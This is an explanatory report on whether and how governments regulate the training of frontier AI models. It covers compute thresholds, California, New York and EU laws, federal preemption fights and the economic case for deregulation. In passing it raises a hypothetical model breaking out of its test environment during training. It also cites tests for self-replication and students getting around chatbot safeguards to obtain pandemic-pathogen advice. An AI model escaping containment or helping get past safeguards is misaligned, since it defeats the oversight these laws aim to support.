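# Deregulating the training of advanced AI: public safety and the free-speech arguments

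## Background: AI training, training rules and free-speech review

Supporters of deregulating AI training believe that governments should place few or no legal duties on companies while they build the most capable AI models. They mainly cite innovation, international competition and the cost of complying with the law. Some also argue that training a model is a form of expression, so laws that restrict it violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Opponents answer that a company can endanger the public while it trains a model, before any customer uses it, and that companies will not guard against this well enough on their own.

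### What happens in a training run

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and together they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these weights with a computation called a training run, rather than by hand.

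To train a language model, developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the prediction, and moves the weight a little in that direction. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this first phase, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

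Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined outputs. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further. They may fine-tune the model on selected examples, such as a large set of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever produced good outputs. An output may count as good because people preferred it or because a program verified it, as with a sum or a piece of code. Developers usually alternate these steps with tests until the model does what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

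Training produces a file of numbers called weights. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall the weights after they are published.

### Where the law can act

A law can impose duties at several points in this process, starting when a developer plans a run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the size of a large run before it starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the legal threshold. The Commission's reasoning is that a company has to reserve the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how big the run will be. During the run, a law can require the developer to protect the weights from theft, test partly trained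 versions or report accidents.

The next stage is internal use, when a developer uses its own model before or without public release, for instance to write code or run experiments. Outsiders know little about this stage. The stage after that is release, when lawmakers have most often intervened with other products. Customers use the model after release, and the law can govern their conduct directly.

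In this dispute, a training rule is a legal duty that a developer takes on by training a model, even if the duty falls due later. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is an example. It applies to companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, a general-purpose model whose training used more computation than a legal threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's obligations as applying mostly at deployment, such as the duty to publish a report before releasing the model. The law reaches back before deployment in one respect, since the largest developers must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable danger that a model contributes to about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.

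Rules on training, outputs and uses work differently. If a legislature worries that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a training rule might require the developer to test for that ability during training. An output rule would forbid the model's operator to supply the instructions, and a use rule would punish the person who acts on them. Use rules already exist in ordinary fields. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, gives the example of a Nevada law that bars schools from using AI to do the work of counsellors. These categories can overlap, however. A statute that told developers to train their models to avoid a certain political opinion would regulate training in form but outputs in substance, and a court would look at the substance.

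### Compute thresholds

Most laws on frontier models need a way of saying which models they mean, and they generally use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. For models that use all their weights on every token, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

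Training a model with 10^12 (one trillion) weights on 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is just above the threshold of 10^26 that US laws usually set, and twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. 30,000 chips of a common high-end type (989 trillion operations per second at peak) would need about 94 days for this run at half their peak speed.

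The answer depends on the model's design, because many recent models activate only some of their weights for each token. If the trillion-weight model used a tenth of its weights for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is still above the European threshold but far below the American one.

Compute thresholds use training compute as an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, either because someone misuses it or because more people rely on it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the measure on practical grounds. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only after training has started. A company that rents out chips can verify the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so small firms mostly fall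 below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold lets through more capable models each year, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. They nonetheless recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning then used so little, usually around 1% of the pre-training total. That advice has become less sound as developers have put more resources into post-training, and the text of SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even a full count can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company had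 concentrated on post-training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", opens a wider gap. It passes on much of the teacher's ability with relatively little computation, and under the European guidelines the computation that trained the teacher does not count towards the student's total. No training threshold covers the extra computation that a model uses when it works longer on a customer's question.

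A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as chips get cheaper. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, many of them based on rough estimates, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Which consideration matters more depends on how dangerous the models near the threshold turn out to be.

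For these reasons, most specialists treat the threshold as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. European law partly follows this approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can submit benchmark results to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer cannot get the model out of the category by promising good safeguards. California adds a financial test, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

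### Training rules from lightest to heaviest

Training rules differ enormously in how far they restrict a developer, and "regulation of training" can refer to any of the six kinds below.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell a public agency about a run or an accident | The EU's notice for runs above 10^25 operations |
| Public disclosure | Publish safety plans or test results | SB 53's safety frameworks |
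| Safety testing | Check the model for dangerous abilities | The EU's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its safety work | The yearly audits in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill |
| Licence | Get approval before starting or continuing | The permit a nuclear plant needs |
| Ban | Not carry out certain runs at all | A moratorium on runs above a set size |

The large step is from audit to licence. Under the first four, a company decides whether to train, though it bears some cost and some exposure to criticism. Under a licence, it cannot train until the agency approves. The order is only approximate, because a rule's details can matter more than its type. A testing duty that forbids further training after a bad result, for example, is close to a licence. Penalties also affect how much a rule constrains a company. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation,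 a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a run, whereas SB 1047 would have tied them to the cost of the compute, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 1047 would also have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before initial training, a requirement on the run itself that SB 53 dropped.

### How an American court handles a free-speech claim

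The First Amendment bars Congress from making a law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court applies the same prohibition to the states. When a company challenges a law under the amendment, a court in effect works through four questions.

A court reviewing a free-speech claim first asks whether there is state action. The First Amendment limits governments, not private parties, so a newspaper that rejects an essay has not censored anyone in the constitutional sense. A statute counts as state action, and so does an official's threat to punish someone for speaking. A developer that voluntarily delays a model has no First Amendment claim over the delay.

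The next question is coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all. Courts enforce competition law against companies that fix prices by email without any free-speech analysis, although the companies are communicating in words. Music and silent protest are covered even when they contain no words. If an activity is not covered, the government needs only a rational link between the law and a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins. One of the main disputes is whether training a model is covered.

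If free-speech protections cover the activity, the court chooses a level of review based largely on whether the law targets speech because of what it communicates.

**Strict scrutiny**, the hardest test for a law to pass, requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's rules that allowed political signs to be larger, and to stay up longer, than signs directing people to a church service. The town said the rules protected its appearance and drivers' safety, but large political signs are no less unsightly or distracting than small church signs.

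Under **intermediate scrutiny**, a law must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. To keep the volume down, New York City required bands at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). The rule applied whatever a band played, and the city did not have to prove that it was the mildest rule that would have worked.

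**Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the lenient test for laws that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. The disclosure requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. In 2009, for example, a federal appeals court upheld New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus.

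Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing systems that block expression before it happens, and of compelled speech, which is expression that the state forces a person or company to make. Zauderer review is a limited exception for compelled speech. The ranking of training rules by burden therefore does not always match the strength of the constitutional objections to them. Public disclosure interferes very little with training, but because it makes a company speak, it can provoke a stronger First Amendment objection than a more burdensome duty to run tests and keep the results private.

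Last, the court decides whether the law passes scrutiny. Under strict and intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the problem is real and that the law fits it. In practice, the choice of scrutiny level often determines the outcome.

### Whether a rule is wise and whether it is constitutional

Debate about training rules often confuses whether a rule would do more good than harm with whether the Constitution lets a legislature enact it. The first question depends on the rule's benefits, harms and timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the timing problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless or harmful and late ones may leave people unprotected. The second question is legal, and judges who uphold a statute are not endorsing it. For example, a reporting duty would probably be lawful but pointless if nobody in government had the staff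 to read the reports. A licensing requirement might prevent a disaster and still be struck down if training turns out to be covered speech.

The same fact can matter more or less depending on whether the question is if a law is good policy or if it is constitutional. Compute is a crude measure of danger. This is a fair criticism of any law that relies on it, and a legislator could vote against a bill for that reason alone. In court, the criticism matters little if training falls outside the First Amendment, because rational-basis review tolerates a loose fit between a law and its purpose. Under strict scrutiny, it could be enough for a court to strike down the law, since the government would have to explain why it burdened harmless large models and left dangerous small ones alone.

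## Which rules on training exist and which have been removed

The United States has repealed only one legal duty on the training of frontier models, a federal reporting requirement that lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. Most of what people call "removing regulation" in this dispute is either a governor's veto of a bill that never took effect or, more often, preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The American debate since 2025 has mostly been about preemption, because states have passed laws on frontier models and Congress has not.

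These meanings need to be distinguished when assessing claims that deregulation has helped or hurt. California's SB 1047, for example, never applied to any company, so its veto cannot have removed an existing burden.

The table gives the main rules and bills as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | Training a model above 10^26 operations, or planning to | Tell the federal government about the run, the security of the weights and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
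| California SB 1047 | Training above 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; yearly audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and pre-release reports; report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
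| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing a frontier model | Safety framework, transparency, incident reporting | Became law in 2026 |
| California SB 813 | A developer's choice to seek certification | None compulsory; a certificate would help in a lawsuit | Introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditing AI systems | Auditors enrol with the state | Introduced in 2025 |
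| Utah HB 286 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties from $500 million in revenue | Publish safety and child protection plans; report incidents within 15 days | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering such a model in the EU; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce risks, secure it and report incidents | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
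| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), federal | Training above 10^26 operations | Safety framework, audits, incident reports; emergency orders | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, with several times 10^26 operations. The American laws therefore already reach models that people use, although commentators sometimes say that no model has crossed the 10^26 threshold.

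The revoked federal duty came from President Biden's October 2023 order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training a model above the threshold, or planning to, had to report on the training run, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly schedule for the reports in September 2024 but never issued the final rule. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the order as the country's main framework for regulating frontier AI, but the reporting duty gave no official the power to stop a training run.

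Under SB 813 as introduced, private bodies could certify models, and a developer with a certificate would have a defence if sued over harm. AB 1405 covers the registration and conduct of AI auditors. Neither bill requires a developer to have a certificate or an audit in order to train a model.

### What SB 1047 would have required before training

SB 1047 is the only bill in the table that attached safety duties to the start of a training run. Before it began to train a covered model, a developer would have had to:

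- put cybersecurity protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model;
- be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant halting the training run as well as every copy of the model under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down;
- make senior staff responsible for the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's attorney general.

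A developer that started a training run without a protocol would have broken the law from the first day, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The requirement was not a licence, because nobody had to approve the protocol.

The bill would also have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or help to cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or accident. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill selected models by their size and cost, without regard to whether people would use them in risky settings.

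SB 53 came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, a year later. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, lists SB 53's main duties as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The largest developers still have to publish a safety framework, which must cover how they secure unreleased weights. SB 53 has none of the requirements that SB 1047 tied to the start of a training run, so developers don't need a shutdown capability or a finished protocol before they train. Wiener also dropped the outside audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, up from 72 hours in SB 1047, but must report within a day if someone's life is in imminent danger.

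New York narrowed its bill in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed that ban and brought the text close to SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

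### Whether any law forbids or licenses a training run

No law in the table that has taken effect forbids a training run or requires a developer to get permission for one. California's law mostly requires disclosure and reporting. The European rules also require a developer to test its most capable models and reduce the risks it finds, but it can start training without approval. New York's law, which takes effect in January, will not ban training or require permission for it either, and Illinois's law is similar, going by the American Enterprise Institute's description. China comes closer to licensing, because a company must pass a security assessment and register most chatbots before it offers them to the public, but these requirements apply to release rather than training.

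Some of these duties could still slow or stop a training run in practice. Under SB 53, California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework, including any promise to pause training when a model reaches some dangerous ability. But the company writes the framework, so it can leave out such a promise. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

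Europe has a stronger version of the same mechanism. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign commit to deciding whether to continue developing a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the European Commission's scrutiny. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. This power applies to sales, not training, but the prospect of losing the European market could well affect what a company chooses to train.

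Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the scope of this duty depends on how one definition is read. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. A model that broke out of its test environment during training and hurt nobody would be hard to fit under that definition, yet it is the kind of event a regulator concerned with training would most want to hear about.

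Even without a licensing statute or other frontier AI law, the US government can abruptly restrict an AI company. In June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The restriction applied to access, not training, and officials lifted it within weeks after informal negotiations. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute limits this power or sets out when officials may use it. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 does not fill this gap because it is voluntary.

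People who want something closer to a licence also mostly want to regulate release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, for example, calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to offer to the public. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, however, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to protect their weights from theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. This would make a security standard a condition of further training, which no American law now does.

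### Attempts to override state law

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, which is how the federal reporting duty ended. It is much harder for the federal government to override state statutes. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress normally has to pass that federal law first.

Republicans in Congress made the broadest attempt at deregulation in 2025. As part of a large budget bill, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and systems, with exceptions for some general laws. The moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill on 1 July 2025. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram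 Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and it made states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to show in court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is hardly any federal statute for a state law on frontier models to conflict with. The funding threat does not require a court ruling, so it may put more pressure on a small state than the lawsuits do.

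The task force had achieved little in court by late 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The rewrite weakened the law, but there was no judgment that would bind California or New York.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has tried a different theory. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts do recognize implied preemption when nobody could obey both laws, or when a state law obstructs what Congress intended. But a policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law, and judges do not have to agree. The Electronic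 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also fits training rules badly. Executive Order 14365 had asked the FTC to look at state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs, on the idea that altered outputs deceive consumers, but a duty to publish a safety plan or report a stolen model does not change any output.

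White House officials have also lobbied state legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote Utah's HB 286, which had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and similar duties. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary that June and plans to bring the bill back in 2027. The letter had no legal force, but of the removal attempts since the 2025 moratorium, it is the one that most plainly stopped a frontier training bill.

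*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) summarises a legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026. The executive branch could not override state AI laws itself, so the framework asks Congress to override those that "impose undue burdens". It recommends against creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. States would keep general laws, such as those that protect children and consumers, and control over their own use of AI. The framework is a set of recommendations, so it changed nobody's legal duties.

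### The FRONTIER Act and section 9(b)

By the summer of 2026, the main proposals in Congress had moved from blocking state rules to exchanging them for federal ones. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models, and the restriction would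 last three years unless Congress extended it (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Trahan's office said that draft would also override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

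The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) rise with a company's size:

- Every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
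- A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must let a federally licensed verification organisation assess whether it keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

Penalties reach $1 million per violation per day. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, which is a weakness if engineers keep producing dangerous abilities with less computation.

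Section 8 contains the strongest power over training in any of these American proposals. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

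It is less clear how early in training this power would begin. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. An order could plainly stop further training of an existing model, but a company still below the threshold in a first run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. Section 8 would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

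In return, section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. This preemption has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for those who use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

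The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the Act passes, which would leave SB 53 unaffected, or obligations beyond the federal ones, which would include SB 53's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which shows what the sponsors intended, but a court would start from the text.

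Section 9(b) also protects more companies than the Act regulates. The federal duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a state wanted a company with a 10^25-operation model to publish its tests for biological weapons risks, Section 9(b) would block the state, and the federal Act would require nothing of the company. However, the clause may not block the strictest kind of training rule. A flat state ban on training runs above a certain size might survive, because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state permit requirement for training probably would not, because the Act's definition of auditing includes approvals that a state makes a condition of training.

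### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, section 9(b) would bar states from going beyond the federal duties in its three areas. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that would change this to floor preemption, under which the federal Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not yet published the full text. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

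The change matters most for companies that only one of the two laws covers. A developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years counts as large under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, because the developer falls short of its $1 billion spending test. The original section 9(b) would still have stopped California from requiring the framework, while a floor would let California keep requiring it. Conversely, a start-up that has spent $3 billion and earned $100 million would have to publish a framework under the federal Act but not under SB 53.

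A federal floor also needs a rule for deciding which law is "more protective". A state might require faster incident reports than the federal Act but set lower penalties. If courts compare the laws one duty at a time, the state's deadline would survive, though its penalties may not. If they compare the laws as a whole, the result could depend on how a judge weighs faster reporting against lower penalties. Nobody can say which method the Act would use until Trahan publishes the text.

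### What the midterm results change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats set the agenda. That makes a ceiling on state law much less likely to pass in the next two years, and a repeat of the bare moratorium even less likely.

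A floor may still not pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump can veto the bill, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. On these numbers, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Wiblin thinks that 60 Senate votes are probably within reach for an AI bill but that an override would be hard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in early December, neither Fiefia nor the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

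If Congress deadlocks, existing state laws will remain and states will probably pass more. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. The Justice Department's task force and the FTC can continue without a vote in Congress, but they would have to persuade judges to strike down or displace state laws that Congress has so far declined to override.

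## The argument for removing rules on training

People who want to remove or block rules on training rely on five premises, though few of them hold all five. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Catastrophic harm from AI is too speculative to legislate on. Free-market policy scholars such as Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argue along these lines.
2. Rules on developers slow innovation and cost more than they save. This is the position of the White House and of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.
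3. State laws that differ from one another multiply the cost. President Trump, CCIA and the libertarian group Americans for Prosperity all make this complaint.
4. Anything that slows training in the United States hands the lead in AI to China. The White House leans heavily on this premise.
5. Compliance burdens entrench the largest firms and hurt developers of open-weight models. Venture investors are its best-known supporters.

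If all five premises are true, governments should not regulate training. Some proponents add that governments should regulate only what people do with finished models. The premises are largely independent, so each needs its own evidence.

### Premise 1: catastrophic harm is too speculative

Nobody has yet traced a disaster on SB 53's scale to a frontier model, so a legislature that acts now has to guess which failures will occur and may require the wrong safeguards. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, criticizes an early version of the RAISE Act on similar grounds. He thinks the danger of biological or chemical weapons comes mainly from access to the precursor materials, and much less from AI. He also observes that developers increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model, so a law that focuses on making the model itself safe may already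 be out of date.

The usual reply is the evidence dilemma, which is that early rules may be wasted but late ones may fail to protect people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it from the January 2025 International AI Safety Report in its analysis of SB 53. According to the report, waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities jump suddenly.

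Whether to regulate early or wait depends on how burdensome the early rule would be, whether a legislature could undo it, and whether a clear warning would come before a disaster. A disclosure law imposes a fairly light burden, and a legislature can repeal it if the danger fades. A ban on large training runs could delay useful medical or scientific work for years, so its supporters need much better evidence.

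Reporting rules also produce some of the evidence that sceptics find missing. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on companies' plans for the next six months and on the results of tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or replicate themselves (Federal Register, 2024). Someone who thinks there is too little evidence has a reason to keep a rule like this. A sceptic could still answer that such tests measure what a model can do in a laboratory, which may be a poor guide to what criminals or terrorists manage to do with it.

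Governor Newsom took a middle position when he vetoed SB 1047. He complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

The evidence has become stronger since then, although unevenly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, this led the White House, which had opposed nearly all such rules, to consider government review of the most capable models before release. The order issued in June made the review voluntary, but the administration no longer treats the danger of cyberattacks as merely speculative.

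The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. The California committee cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots for an hour, got around the safeguards, and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on producing them. The students did not make anything, so the exercise shows only that chatbots had made information easier to get. Rinehart's point about materials still holds, and laboratory work still requires practical skill.

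### Premise 2: rules cost more than they save

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by calling for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation". The economic argument is that compliance takes up skilled people's time and can delay useful products, which deprives everyone who would have used them of the benefits in the meantime.

CCIA has put the largest number on this loss. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) reaches that total by adding two amounts:

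- $39 billion from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting. Wagener starts from a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a 3% saving, which he expects contractors to pass on in lower prices.
- $561 billion from higher tax revenue. He takes a forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, adds up the extra output for each year from 2026 (about $3.2 trillion in all), and assigns 17.3% of it to the Treasury, which is the government's usual share.

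The second amount has a serious flaw. The 1.5% forecast comes from Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it and did not study state laws. Wagener nonetheless labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs", crediting preemption with everything AI is expected to add. That would be correct only if state laws would otherwise cancel AI's entire economic benefit for ten years, but Wagener claims only that adoption would "slow significantly" without preemption. If state laws held back a tenth of the benefit, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. He offers no evidence for that or any other fraction.

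CCIA's estimate is too high by Arnon's own figures. His analysis, which he calls very preliminary, finds that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, and CCIA's figure for preemption alone is 50% larger. The Congressional Budget Office already expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. It made that forecast in February 2026, when no federal law had overridden the states.

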